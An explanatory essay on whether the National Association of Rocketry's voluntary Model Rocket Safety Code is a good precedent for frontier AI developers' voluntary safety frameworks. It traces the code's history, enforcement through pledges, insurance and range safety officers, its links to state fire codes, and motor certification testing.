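# The Model Rocket Safety Code as a precedent for voluntary AI developer safety standards

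## Model rockets, AI developers and rules that bind only members

Model rocket hobbyists build small rockets out of paper, wood and plastic and fly them on factory-made motors. The hobby's main association in the United States, the National Association of Rocketry (NAR), dates from 1957 and publishes the Model Rocket Safety Code, a short list of promises about how to build and fly a rocket. The NAR can punish only its own members for breaking the code. Anyone can buy a rocket in a hobby shop without joining, yet the hobby has a very good safety record.

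Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have adopted safety standards of a similar form. The standards apply only to companies that sign a set of commitments or publish their own. Does rocketry's record give reason to trust such standards?

The strength of the precedent depends on what made model rocketry safe, and two well-placed sources disagree about that. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety Codes* page credits the code, calling the record "solidly rooted in a successful Safety Code program". NASA's *Model Solid Rocket Engine*, a teaching page, credits ready-made motors, saying that before shops sold them, many young builders lost limbs or their lives mixing fuel. The two explanations overlap because the code includes a promise to use factory-made motors. But if NASA is right, the hobby became safe mostly because of a product, and a child who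 had never read the code was nearly as safe as one who had. The code would then be a much weaker precedent for voluntary AI standards.

### How a model rocket works

The motor is a single-use tube of heavy cardboard. It has a clay or ceramic nozzle at the rear, then the propellant, a delay charge and an ejection charge, in that order toward the front. An electric igniter lights the propellant at the nozzle end, and the flame travels forward through the tube while hot gas rushes out of the back and drives the rocket up. When the flame reaches the delay charge, thrust stops and the rocket coasts for two to eight seconds, depending on the motor. The ejection charge then sets off a small explosion that blows gas forward, pops off the nose cone and pushes out the parachute.

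The flier has to pick the right delay. NASA's *Model Rocket Engine Designation* explains that if the delay is too short, the parachute opens while the rocket is still climbing, and if it is too long, the rocket may hit the ground before the parachute opens. No one can shut the motor down in flight. An operator can stop a liquid-fuelled rocket by cutting the fuel, but can stop a solid-fuelled one only by destroying its casing. So nearly all the choices that keep a flight safe come before ignition, which is probably part of the reason that about a dozen short rules can cover the hobby.

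Every motor carries a printed code such as C6-3, which the National Association of Rocketry's *Standard Motor Codes* page decodes. The 6 is the average thrust in newtons and the 3 is the delay in seconds. The letter gives the class of total impulse, meaning the thrust added up over the whole burn:

total impulse = average thrust × burn time

The letter on a motor gives the range of its total impulse, measured in newton-seconds. The range for a C motor is 5.01 to 10, so a particular C motor may deliver only 5.5. The number after the letter is the average thrust in newtons, so a C6 that delivers the full 10 newton-seconds burns for about 1.7 seconds, and a C10 for about one.

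Each letter doubles the maximum impulse of the one before, so the limit is 2.5 newton-seconds for A, 5 for B and 10 for C. Below A are fractional classes, down to one-eighth A. Model rockets use motors up to class G, which has a limit of 160 newton-seconds. Classes H to O are for high-power rockets, which certified adults fly under stricter rules, and an O motor may have up to 256 times the impulse of the largest G. According to the National Association of Rocketry's *Laws & Regulations* page, a rocket also counts as high-power if its motor averages more than 80 newtons of thrust, if its motors together exceed 320 newton-seconds, or if it weighs more than 1,500 grams at liftoff.

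### The first motors and the founding of the NAR

Children were flying rockets long before there was a standard motor or any safety code. Companies sold rocket kits by mail from the 1920s into the early 1950s, according to Gizmodo's *The Dangerous Origins of Model Rocketry*. In the late 1950s, the start of the Space Age drew in many more teenagers, who built rockets out of metal and mixed their own propellant, often with terrible results. Some engineers wanted this to stop, and in January 1959 the American Rocket Society passed a motion against all amateur experiments with propellants.

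Orville Carlisle, a shoe salesman and fireworks hobbyist in Norfolk, Nebraska, had already designed a rocket that fliers could launch without mixing propellant. He applied for a patent in August 1954 and received it in July 1958. *Toy rocket* (1958) describes a replaceable cartridge with two charges, one to lift the rocket and one to eject the parachute. The parachute charge cannot light until the lifting charge has burned out. The flier inserts a new cartridge for each flight and never handles loose powder.

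G. Harry Stine supplied the safety rules. According to the Museum of Flight's *Harry Stine*, he had run range operations at a US Navy missile test facility at White Sands, where he also answered enquiries from young people who wanted to build rockets. These enquiries prompted him to write a magazine article on rocket safety in 1957. Carlisle read it, wrote to Stine and sent him samples. The two went into business that year as Model Missiles, Inc., the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors.

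The association followed within weeks. *Early Model Rocket Timeline* (Pfeiffer and Dean, 2005), an online chronology compiled by hobbyists, says Carlisle, Stine and Barbara Stine incorporated it as the Model Missile Association on 5 November 1957. It took its present name in October 1958. Its founders were also in the business of selling rockets, and most states had laws that would have classed model rockets as fireworks and, in many places, kept them out of shops. According to the hobby site RocketReviews, Stine helped form the association partly to persuade states to adopt friendlier laws. This matters for the precedent because the people who wrote the rules sought legislation from the beginning, and they needed the hobby to be safe and to look safe, or governments could have kept it illegal.

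Model Missiles could not make motors fast enough. In July 1958 Vernon Estes, whose father was in the fireworks business, offered to make them better and cheaper. He built a machine, partly from junkyard parts, that one of its operators nicknamed Mabel. RocketReviews' *Mabel's First Motor* records that the first production run, on 16 January 1959, made 500 motors, which Model Missiles bought for seven cents each. Mabel could make a motor about every five and a half seconds, which was more than Model Missiles could use. The company folded around the end of 1959 according to the hobbyists' chronology, though the Museum of Flight's *Inspiring Rockets* gives 1966. Estes went on to sell motors and kits under his own name.

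Packing the black powder was still dangerous, and Estes's workers now bore that risk. In the Museum of Flight interview *How to Build a Rocket Engine*, Estes recalls that an early accident left Mabel's operator with severe burns. He then enclosed the powder, ran vent pipes through the roof, put the controls outside and told staff not to stay in the building while the machine ran. One windy day a worker stayed inside. Something went wrong, but because the vents worked, he had only minor injuries. In later versions a concrete barrier separated the operator from the powder. The safety code played no part in these changes, because it governs people who fly rockets, not the factories that fill the motors.

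### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer's safety framework states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and what it will do if it finds them. Each company usually writes its own framework, whereas the NAR's code is one text for a whole hobby. Developers have also made joint commitments and share safety practices through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate these companies, treats such efforts as self-regulation, meaning that the companies write and enforce their own rules.

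Most of these commitments began as voluntary partly because developers had the expertise and staff to write tests for models that few outsiders understood. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* makes that expertise central to its case for industry safety bodies, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) observes that much regulation in new or technically difficult fields starts inside the industry. Fear of government intervention can also push an industry to act. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, found that private groups more often restrain themselves when a government looks ready to step in, and that governments usually turn the resulting rules into formal requirements later. This has started to happen with AI, where three states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to the US policy group ARI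 (2026).

### What the word "voluntary" hides

People call both the NAR's code and the AI commitments voluntary. That label conflates three questions that can have different answers for the same rule: whom it formally binds, whom it affects in practice, and what law backs it.

Formally, the rocketry codes bind members. The safety code of the country's other rocketry association, the Tripoli Rocketry Association (2024), governs "the actions of Tripoli members at any launch". Likewise, an AI commitment binds the companies that signed it, and a company's own framework binds that company, to the extent that a promise can be binding without a body to enforce it.

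Most people who bought model rockets in the 1960s must have been outside the NAR. Time's *Hobbies*, a report on the association's eighth national meet, put its membership at 2,000 and the yearly sales of Estes's company at about $1.3 million. If only members had bought from Estes, each would have had to spend some $650 a year there, when motors cost as little as 25 cents and kits between $1.25 and $15. The NAR's rules can still reach outsiders because, by its own account, its codes come with every kit, motor and catalogue sold in the country, though young buyers may not read them. It is hard to see an equivalent for AI. A developer that has signed nothing meets its rivals' standards only if it chooses to copy them, or if a customer, an insurer or a government insists.

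According to the National Association of Rocketry (NAR), the hobby's rules rest on federal regulations and the codes of the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes model safety laws. NAR officials say its safety codes are abridged versions of those fire codes, in language that fliers of all ages can use. Where a state has adopted the fire code, even a flier who does not belong to the NAR may be legally required to do roughly what its members promise to do.

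The law behind AI commitments is newer and patchier. California requires developers to publish their approach to outside standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* notes that some bills elsewhere would go further and require developers to adopt a framework that incorporates such standards. Courts can also give standards legal force, though more slowly. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI harms, says American judges often look to an industry's customs and standards when deciding whether a company took enough care. A standard that enough developers follow could therefore count against a developer that never signed it, but only after somebody has been harmed and has sued.

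*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers a theoretical argument for binding only those who sign. It uses a mathematical model of developers racing for supremacy in some area of AI. In the model, punishing every developer that takes risks, whatever the circumstances, can leave society worse off. Letting developers choose whether to pledge, and punishing only those who break a pledge, gave good outcomes in every short-race scenario in the paper. The result depends on that punishment, which may come from other developers or from an institution, so it does not support pledges that nobody enforces. The model also assumes a race, and most model rocket hobbyists are not racing each other.

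Nobody appears to have compared the NAR's code with the AI commitments in print. Writers looking for precedents have turned to larger and more dangerous technologies. RAND researchers compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on aviation and nuclear power. Loke began with 20 leads and judged six similar enough to AI to examine closely, among them the physicists who tried to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939 and 1940, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Loke does not discuss rocketry. The nearest match is Small Wars Journal's *Rockets, Radio and RNA*, which compares amateur rocketry and ham radio with do-it-yourself biology, but it is about how hobbyists drive innovation. A comparison with AI therefore has to rely on the records of the code and the commitments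 themselves.

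## The safety code and how it reaches members and non-members

In October 1958 the magazine American Modeler printed the association's Model Missile Safety Code, 15 promises in the first person, with a commentary by Stine. Eight of the promises were about making motors. Stine explained in *Be Smart! Be Safe!* (1958) that a reader could build his own if he first studied the subject in a library and then worked under a teacher, engineer, scientist or other adult. The reader also had to keep propellant below 125°F, wear a shatterproof face shield, and avoid liquid fuels, blasting caps and a list of unstable chemicals.

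Stine's readers needed the advice. The photographs with the article show a young builder with his hand bandaged after an earlier misfire, and a steel rocket that blew apart at 100 feet because its propellant was unstable. Yet the 1958 code did not ban metal, limit weight or require a parachute. Nor did Stine tell readers to buy factory-made motors instead, even though his own company was already selling them.

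By February 1970, the code had fliers promise to use only preloaded, factory-made motors and never to use metal for structural parts. A rocket could weigh no more than 453 grams, about a pound, with no more than 113 grams of propellant, and it needed a parachute or something similar to bring it down safely. The code no longer included rules about chemicals and face shields, since nobody who kept the new promises would need them. It kept the 1958 flight rules, which required electrical ignition from a distance, a clear field and a nearly vertical launch, and banned targets, warheads and flying in high wind.

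It is hard to establish exactly when the code dropped home-made motors. In an online discussion soon after the cut to 11 rules, Bob Kaplow and other long-time fliers pieced the code's history together from memory. They recalled ten rules in the mid-1960s, revisions late in that decade and in the 1980s, and the cut from 14 rules to 11 around 2001. One flier also remembered that Estes's catalogue of 1967 or 1968 warned about eye injuries from the launch rod, the thin rod that guides a rocket as it takes off, when the NAR's own code did not. The 1970 code has that warning. If his memory was right, Estes, a manufacturer, gave the warning before the NAR did.

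The 1988 version raised the weight limit to 1,500 grams, more than three times the 1970 limit, and the propellant limit to 125 grams, only a tenth more. In a later thread with the flier Jerry Irvine (2005), Kaplow wrote that the NAR had studied larger rockets in the mid-1980s and found no increase in risk before accepting them. He also wrote that members at the 1991 national meet flew certified reloadable motors, which have a metal casing that the flier refills with factory-made propellant. But the 1988 text allowed only pre-loaded motors and forbade reloading. Unless the code was revised in between, members flew motors for about ten years that the association welcomed but its code prohibited.

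| | 1958 | 1970 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Motors | Home-made allowed, after study and under supervision | Factory-made and pre-loaded | Certified and commercially made |
| Maximum weight | No limit | 453 g | 1,500 g |
| Maximum propellant | No limit | 113 g | 125 g |
| Distance from the launcher | No figure | 10 ft | 15 or 30 ft |
| Wind | Not "windy" | Not "high" | Up to 20 mph |
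| Launch angle | Within 30° of vertical | Within 30° of vertical | Within 30° of vertical |
| Launch site | Large and clear; flier calculates the size | Cleared area | Minimum size for each motor class |

Over the years, set numbers replaced the flier's own judgement. In 1958 a flier had to measure his motor's thrust on a postage scale, time the burn with a stopwatch and use a physics textbook to work out how much land he needed. Now he looks up the land required for the letter on his motor. A ten-year-old can follow this rule, and a bystander can check it with a tape measure.

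### What each rule guards against

The National Association of Rocketry's *Model Rocket Safety Code* gives few reasons for its rules. Stine's commentary provides many of those reasons, because so many of the old flight rules survive. Others appear in monthly columns by Steve Lubliner, chair of the NAR's safety committee, including *Launch Fever* (2024).

The limits on materials and size reduce the harm a rocket can do when it hits something. The nose, body and fins must be light and non-metal, and the whole rocket may weigh no more than 1,500 grams at liftoff. Stine warned that even a six-ounce rocket was dangerous if it came down from 1,000 feet. Today's limit is nearly nine times that weight, so a falling rocket can still do harm, but the limit caps the damage, and a cardboard tube will crumple where a steel one would not. The limits of 125 grams of propellant and 320 newton-seconds of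 total impulse, equivalent to two of the largest G motors, restrict how fast and far the rocket can travel.

The motor rule requires fliers to use certified motors and forbids tampering with them. Stine explained that a crack in the propellant exposes more surface to the flame, which raises the pressure inside the tube and makes the motor explode. Drilling into a factory-made motor or repacking it could have the same effect.

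Ignition must be electrical because a launch can't be called off once a fuse is lit. The launch switch must return to "off" when released, and a safety interlock, usually a removable key, must be in the same circuit so that the switch alone cannot fire the motor. If the motor doesn't fire, the flier disconnects the power and keeps everyone away for 60 seconds, because a motor that lights late is most dangerous to anyone bending over it.

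People must stand at least 15 feet from the rocket at launch when the motor is a D or smaller, and at least 30 feet away for anything larger. Lubliner explains that the motor may burst, or the rocket may be unstable and fly off sideways. He advises more room for a rocket of unusual design. The current rule is slightly stricter than the 1988 one, which allowed 15 feet for motors of up to 30 newton-seconds, while a D motor has at most 20. When more than ten rockets are launched together, the minimum distance is 1.5 times the highest altitude expected of any of them, so 300 feet if that altitude is 200 feet.

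The launcher must point within 30 degrees of vertical. This rule is weaker than it looks. If air resistance is ignored, a rocket whose parachute never opens comes down at roughly this distance:

distance = 2 × height it would reach if fired straight up × sin(2 × tilt from vertical)

Ignoring drag, a rocket that can climb 1,000 feet would land 2,000 feet away if fired at 45 degrees. (Stine put the distance at about 1,700 feet, presumably because he allowed for drag.) At the permitted 30 degrees from vertical, the same calculation still gives about 1,730 feet. The distance shrinks quickly only near the vertical, to about 350 feet at five degrees.

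The minimum launch site is 50 feet for the smallest motors, 100 for an A, 200 for a B, 400 for a C and 500 for a D. It is 1,000 feet for E, F and G motors and 1,500 for a pair of Gs. A rocket launched at the maximum permitted tilt could therefore leave a legal field if its parachute failed. The angle rule protects people mainly in combination with the site minimums and the rule that every rocket must carry a parachute, streamer or other recovery system. At the National Association of Rocketry's *NAR Town Hall* (2024), its president, John Hochheimer, listed the top safety concerns as unsafe recovery, then fires, rockets leaving the site and rockets hitting cars. He attributed unsafe recovery to bad launcher angles and failed recovery systems.

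Wind makes the angle problem worse because a rocket with fins turns into it. Stine warned that a strong wind could tip the rocket over to horizontal flight. The code's present wind limit is 20 miles per hour. The exhaust can start a fire, so the site must have no dry grass near the pad, and the launcher needs a metal plate or similar deflector to keep the exhaust off the ground. Flame-resistant wadding protects the parachute from the ejection charge.

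Fliers may not launch into clouds or near aircraft. Lubliner explains that a flier who cannot see an aircraft, or a pilot who cannot see the rocket, cannot avoid a collision. The ban on targets and explosive payloads is obviously for safety, but Stine also wanted people to class model rockets with model aeroplanes, and he wrote that shooting at targets would put them in the same class as firearms.

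Two of the hazards are unrelated to flight. The end of a launch rod can injure the eye of someone leaning over it, so it must be above eye level or capped. Fliers also must not try to recover a rocket from a power line or tall tree, because the attempt may be dangerous even though the rocket no longer is.

### The pledge and the power to expel

Everyone who joins the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) signs a pledge to follow the code. Members have disagreed about which activities it covers. An older set of NAR by-laws applied it to "all non-professional rocket activities", which would include mixing fuel at home. In *Re*, an undated newsgroup thread, Abdur-Rasheed quoted an application form that covered all of a member's "sport rocketry activities" and suggested limiting the pledge to activities under the NAR's auspices. David Weinshenker, who flew at NAR launches and also belonged to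 an amateur group, replied that the NAR's definition of sport rocketry excluded amateur rocketry, so his pledge didn't cover his amateur projects.

The by-laws have since moved closer to Abdur-Rasheed's position. The revision that trustees approved at a National Association of Rocketry meeting (2023) limits the pledge to "NAR-related rocket activities", so a member flying alone may now arguably do things he has promised not to do at club launches.

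The penalties are censure, suspension and expulsion. A committee of three senior members appointed by the president hears the case. The accused member gets at least 30 days' notice of the charges and at least 21 days to review a written summary of the evidence, and may answer in person or in writing. If documents give reasonable evidence that the member broke the code, the president must suspend the member until the hearing, for up to a year.

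There is little sign that the National Association of Rocketry suspends or expels members. Its board minutes for January 2023 and for July, August and October 2024 record no such case. That is a small sample, since the association's *Board Minutes/Conference Calls* page lists some two dozen other meetings from 2024 to early 2026. Cases may also exist that never reached the public minutes, because trustees can talk in private. The association's *NAR Trustee Working Session* (2024) records an hour of private discussion at the October meeting, though the listed topics were matters such as dues and employee benefits.

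The closest thing to a case came up in July 2024, when the National Association of Rocketry's trustees discussed a member's scholarship essay about mixing his own rocket fuel and "blowing up the patio" (*NAR Trustee Working Session*, 2024). They agreed that the secretary should write to him, copying his parent, to remind them that the safety codes prohibited this. The secretary would also point him to the Tripoli Rocketry Association's website, which has pages on experimental rocketry.

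The member's own essay looks like documentary evidence of a breach, yet the minutes record neither a suspension nor a hearing. Perhaps the trustees thought that the patio was outside "NAR-related" activity, or that a letter would do a young enthusiast more good than a hearing. Either would be a sensible reason to send only a reminder, even though the member had admitted to the very thing the modern code exists to prevent.

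At the same meeting, the trustees discussed whether to bar an almost ready-made kit from the test flights that qualify people for high-power rockets. Hochheimer said that enforcing any such policy looked impossible, and he preferred to explain what the association wanted people to do. Another trustee, Jim Wilkerson, doubted that education would change the behaviour of people in a hurry to qualify, and wanted standards as well as education.

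The NAR has threatened expulsion at least once, if a second-hand account is right. A participant in the thread with Irvine, citing old issues of Model Rocketry magazine, wrote that in 1969 a company called Vashon was introducing a rocket with an aluminium body and a motor driven by cold gas. The NAR's testing committee warned members that flying it would break the safety code and lead to their expulsion. Vashon obtained permission from the federal aviation authorities in January 1970, and by that May the NAR had certified its motors. The threat applied for about a year and concerned a product more than anyone's conduct on the field.

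### Insurance, land and the right to refuse a flight

A member of the National Association of Rocketry has more to lose from an uninsured accident than from a disciplinary committee. Membership includes liability insurance, which the association's *Insurance* page puts at $5 million for each incident, but only members who follow the code are covered. The association warns in *Insurance Questions* that its insurance is "null and void" if an accident involves a breach, and gives uncertified motors as an example. A member who injures someone with a home-made motor therefore faces the claim without that insurance, even if the association never holds a hearing.

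Even a careful flier may have to pay part of a claim. The National Association of Rocketry's *Insurance Questions/Claims* page, from an older version of its website, sets a deductible of $5,000 per claim. The member pays $1,000 of it on the first claim and the full $5,000 on any later one. Hochheimer confirmed at the 2024 town hall that the flier still paid the first $1,000. He added that the policy does not cover damage to cars, so the car's owner and the flier have to settle that through their own insurers.

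The condition applies to each flier separately. The National Association of Rocketry tells prospective members that fliers who follow the code keep their coverage even at an event where others are breaking it. This gives members a reason to follow the code themselves but little reason to stop others from breaking it.

Another weakness of enforcing the code through insurance is that insurers check compliance only after an accident. A flier who launches in a 25-mile-an-hour wind without hitting anything faces no penalty, and may conclude that the wind limit is too strict. When a breach does lead to an accident, the lack of cover also hurts the victim, who must try to collect from the flier personally.

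Fliers may need the insurance just to get a launch site. The best local fields tend to belong to schools, parks departments and private owners, and the NAR says they are likely to insist on insurance. Local clubs, which the NAR calls sections, can obtain certificates that cover the landowner. At the start of 2023, 164 of the 238 sections had at least one such certificate, covering 356 sites in total. The official who reported these figures to the trustees called free site insurance one of the main reasons that people form a section and renew its charter each year. The NAR says sections' sites also get $1 million of fire insurance.

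The National Association of Rocketry's *Launch Site Land-owners Packet* (2014) includes the code, along with a summary of the insurance, a sample certificate and a report on the hobby's safety, to help persuade landowners to host launches. A landowner has no stake in rocketry's reputation and can simply refuse. A section that lost its field after a fire would have to look for another, and the fire would probably make other landowners harder to persuade. Losing a field is a more immediate penalty than any in the by-laws, and it affects the whole club, which gives members a reason to watch each other that the insurance policy does not.

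The range safety officer enforces the code on the field. Lubliner writes that nobody running a launch may overrule this officer's decision on safety. The officer can refuse a flight, or a whole type of rocket, even when everything is within the code, and usually does so because of the weather, the field or the rocket's design. Lubliner draws a comparison with the space shuttle Challenger, which managers launched in 1986 after dismissing engineers' doubts about its solid rocket motors in the cold. Hobbyists feel a smaller version of the same pressure because they have paid a launch fee, driven for hours, and are running out of the time agreed for high flights. He calls this impatience "launch fever" and warns that safety officers can catch it too.

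The contest rules on the *24. Payload* page of the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) give the safety officer full authority over safety on the field and the power to disqualify any entry that does not seem reasonably safe. The NAR also runs a training programme in which members with high-power certification check in rockets and act as safety officers on a working range under a mentor.

The safety officer's check is a much better safeguard than an insurance exclusion because it happens before ignition. It also covers guests, who have signed no pledge but still need permission to fly. The check can fail, however. Lubliner describes a launch where a man on a ladder, filing a hole in an upright rocket to reach its electronics, apparently set off a charge that fired the nose cone. No one was hurt, but Lubliner thought range staff should not allow that sort of work at the pad.

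The officer is present only at organised launches. In early 2023 about 4,072 of some 9,010 members, or 45%, had told the NAR that they belonged to a section, though the official who compiled the count thought the true share was higher. Even so, a fair number of members must do much of their flying without an officer there to stop them.

### Reaching people who never join

Stine ended his 1958 commentary by hoping that readers would follow the rules "whether you are a member of the MMA [Model Missile Association] or not". Since then, the code has reached non-members mainly through a printed sheet, which the NAR says comes with every kit. Estes made a slightly weaker claim in an information sheet from around 2012, that nearly every Estes product and publication included a copy.

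Estes once printed the 1970 code with a signature line, where members of the Estes Model Rocketry Program promised to follow all the rules faithfully. Both the NAR and the hobby industry's trade association had approved the text. A child who signed it made much the same promise as an NAR member without joining the NAR. There was no stated penalty for breaking the promise, and Estes probably could not have known whether children followed the rules at home.

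Teachers and youth leaders probably do more to spread the code than either piece of paper. Estes said that more than 25,000 school and youth-group settings used its rockets each year, and named the Boy Scouts, the Girl Scouts, 4-H and the Civil Air Patrol among the organisations with rocketry programmes. Its education page, *Model Rocketry Safety*, tells these users to read and understand the code before a launch, and offers a video explaining each rule. An adult in such a group can do the range safety officer's job by holding the key to the launch controller, keeping children behind a line and cancelling the launch if the wind picks up, though a particular teacher may not do so.

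Some institutions outside the hobby also pass the rules on. *Model Rock Safety* (2022), from the insurance broker Alliant Insurance Services, recommends following the code "as much as possible" but sets much tighter limits, with no flights above 500 feet and no motors over 5 newton-seconds, the top of the B class. The National Fire Protection Association prints the NAR's text as an annex to its *Code for Model Rocketry* (2016), according to that document's contents list.

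All this matters because so few rocket fliers are members. Estes claimed that more than a million children and adults took part in its model rocketry each year. The NAR had 9,186 members in August 2024:

9,186 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.9%

The two figures are about 12 years apart, but membership was about 7,440 in 2020 and 9,347 in August 2023, and even the higher number is under 1% of a million. The figure of a million is less reliable, because it comes from Estes, which sells rockets, was arguing that its products were popular and safe, and did not explain how it had counted. It may include pupils who launched only one rocket, but it leaves out people who flew only other brands. Even if Estes overstated the total tenfold, members would be only about 9% of participants.

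Members presumably fly far more often than the average customer and so account for a larger share of flights than of customers. They are also mostly adults. The median member in August 2024 was 49 years old, and only 669 members, about 7%, were under 16. At the National Association of Rocketry's *NAR Town Hall and Business Meeting* (2023), Hochheimer reported 4,562 high-power certifications among 9,347 members. So around half of the people the NAR can discipline have qualified to fly rockets too big for the model rocket code, and the NAR cannot discipline most children who fly store-bought kits.

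Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether buyers such as those children read the sheet, or watched a sample of launches to see whether they obey it. The NAR and Estes report how widely they distribute the code, not whether people follow it. Lubliner offers a little evidence about beginners, writing that new fliers often fail to secure their motors properly and that rockets come apart in the air too often, especially when novices are flying. But he is describing workmanship, and only among novices at an organised launch where someone could help them.

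A child can follow much of the code without having read it. Building a kit as instructed, buying the recommended motor and using the manufacturer's launch pad and controller satisfies the rules on materials, motors, ignition and size, and most of the rule on recovery. The controller's cable also keeps the child at a distance. Estes lists the engines, controller and pad among the things that make its rockets safe before it mentions the code. The National Association of Rocketry's *Rocket Safety* page also partly credits the factory-made motor for the hobby's safety. The equipment does not enforce the remaining rules, such as those on wind, dry grass and recovering rockets from trees. For these, the child has only the sheet or a nearby adult to go by.

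## Fire codes, motor testing and federal exemptions

The National Fire Protection Association's fire code, NFPA 1122, extends the hobby's rules to non-members in states that adopt it. The code grew out of a dispute in the 1960s, when some fire officials wanted to condemn model rocketry altogether.

### How the NAR came to help write the fire code

Around the middle of that decade, NAR representative Kukowski spoke at a fire-safety meeting to show officials that the NAR and the manufacturers were reducing accidents with amateur rockets, and to ask for help writing a standard for makers and fliers. His hosts did not know that a delegation from a western state planned to introduce a resolution condemning model rocketry and calling on the NFPA to act against it. After Kukowski spoke, the attendees postponed any judgement and approved talks between the NAR and the NFPA's Pyrotechnics Committee.

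This account comes from *Model Rocketeer* (1968), a page of NAR news in American Aircraft Modeler. Its writer was certain that Kukowski had prevented a condemnation. The NAR's own news page is not a neutral source, but later events fit its account. The NFPA invited Stine to join the committee, and two years later its national convention passed a tentative code without dissent. The committee also invited the manufacturers to help improve the text. The final version was due for a vote in May 1968.

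The negotiations may also have changed the NAR's own code, which began to ban home-made motors at some point between 1958 and 1970. The fire marshals were worried about accidents with amateur rockets, and the 2013 edition of the NFPA's fire code still listed discouraging home-made rockets as one of its purposes. If the officials insisted on the ban, the most important promise in the safety code began as a condition of staying legal. But the NAR could equally have proposed the ban itself to win them over.

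The NAR's safety code predates the fire code by ten years, but its rules now come from the fire code. When a member asked for new rules on launch systems, Lubliner (2024), in *Safety*, replied that the content of the NAR's codes depends partly on expertise outside the association. Because those codes are now abridged versions of the NFPA's, his committee drafts revisions to match the NFPA's changes. The NAR still has some influence, because two of its representatives sit on the Pyrotechnics Committee, along with people from the Tripoli Rocketry Association, motor manufacturers, fire enforcement, testing laboratories and insurance. But if the NAR loosened its code alone, members who followed the looser rule could be breaking state law.

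The NFPA published the current edition, dated 2026, in May 2025. The edition helps fliers use ordinary software to work out the minimum launch site for a particular kit or original design, which is roughly what Stine expected them to do with a textbook in 1958. The other changes are minor.

### Adoption by the states

NFPA codes are not legally binding until a government adopts them. The 1968 article described several ways this could happen. Some states adopted every NFPA code automatically. In others, the state fire marshal or ordinary citizens had to get the code through the legislature. Elsewhere, each county or city decided for itself.

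Most states now adopt the rocketry code, NFPA 1122, indirectly, through a general fire code (NFPA 1 or the International Fire Code) that requires people to follow it. The National Association of Rocketry lists 46 states that have done this, all except Arizona, California, New York and Oregon, and adds that a specific state or local law can override the code.

The true number may be a little different. California is not on the list, but the *Model Rocket Standards and Use* section of the California Code of Regulations makes parts of the 1987 edition compulsory, which would bring the total to 47. New York may also belong on the list. An old forum post by a hobbyist calling himself shockie, *states that have adopted nfpa 1122 1125 1127*, counted New York among 15 states that had adopted the International Fire Code statewide. It listed another 17, including Texas and Ohio, where only some cities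 or counties had adopted the code. The NAR counts Texas and Ohio as statewide, perhaps because they have adopted it statewide since then.

Indiana is on both lists, but in the forum thread *Do vendors actually check credentials before selling motors?* a rocket flier quotes an Indiana rule under which NFPA 1122 is "not enforceable". That rule concerns firework displays, so the state's general fire code may still incorporate NFPA 1122. Anyone who needs certainty has to ask locally, as NFSA's *Code Tracker*, a list of state fire codes, also advises.

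States also adopt different editions. The Connecticut Administrative Code's *Adopted standard* adopts the 1997 edition, while the Massachusetts Board of Fire Prevention Regulations' *Model Rockets* uses the 2002 edition with the state's own changes. The NFPA has published seven editions since the 1987 one that California uses. The NAR updates its code to match new editions, so the rules a member promises to follow may differ slightly from the law in their state.

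Some officials apply the NAR's text directly. *Model Rocket Safety*, a bulletin from the Orange County Fire Authority in California, tells residents that they need no permit but "shall follow" the NAR's safety code as well as state regulations. The bulletin may not be enforceable by itself, but it does not distinguish between NAR members and nonmembers.

Legal penalties can be small. Under the New Jersey Department of Labor's *Model Rocketry Act and Regulations*, the penalty for a violation is $100, far less than a member could lose by voiding his insurance. Fire marshals can't watch every park and back garden, so the law probably affects most fliers more by limiting what shops may sell them than by fining them.

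### Testing motors before sale

A separate code, NFPA 1125 (*Code for the Manufacture of Model Rocket and High Power Rocket Motors*), governs motor manufacturers. It covers safety inside the factory, where Estes once had to devise his own protections. The 2026 edition, for example, adds requirements for evacuating the building when there is lightning. NFPA 1125 also sets the tests a commercial motor must pass to be certified.

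NAR volunteers do much of this testing. The *Standards & Testing Committee Motor Testing Manual* (Krech, 2011) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a motor company, or any business tie to one, from the testing committee. A manufacturer must prove that it has complied with federal explosives licensing and that its motors have a transport classification. It then pays $25 for each type of single-use motor, or $40 for each reloadable type, and sends at least 11 motors in their retail packaging, with at least three of each delay time.

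The testers prepare each motor by following the printed instructions. The manufacturer's staff may watch but may not help or give advice, because the committee is also checking that a customer could prepare the motor without help. The testers then fix the motor to a stand, fire it and record its thrust at least 500 times a second. If the total impulse puts the motor in a different letter class from the one on its label, the manufacturer normally has to change the label or submit the motor again.

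The manufacturer must also document what would happen if the motor burst. The fragments must fly mostly lengthwise, and no farther than 10 feet for motors under 30 newton-seconds or 20 feet for larger model rocket motors. The safety code keeps people at least 15 or 30 feet away, which is 50 percent farther. A flier who obeys the distance rule is therefore also relying on a rule for manufacturers that he has probably never heard of.

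Eleven motors are enough to reveal a bad design but not a rare fault. If one motor in a hundred were defective, the chance that a sample of 11 contained no defective motor would be:

0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90

Such a motor would pass about nine times in ten, so later checks matter. Certification lasts five years, after which the committee fires at least six more motors. If the total impulse of any of them differs from the original average by more than 13.1%, the manufacturer has to go through full testing again.

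Customers' malfunction reports can lead to an earlier retest. The committee contacts the manufacturer when one type of motor accounts for at least 20% of all reports over 12 months, and may recall the motor for testing if the explanation is unsatisfactory. The threshold is crude because it ignores how many of each motor people fly. A popular motor could reach it simply because more of them are flown, and if six types drew equal numbers of reports, none would reach it. A motor that fails catastrophically in the retest loses its certification at once, and the committee must notify members within seven days. Other results from failed tests stay confidential unless the committee's chair agrees to release them.

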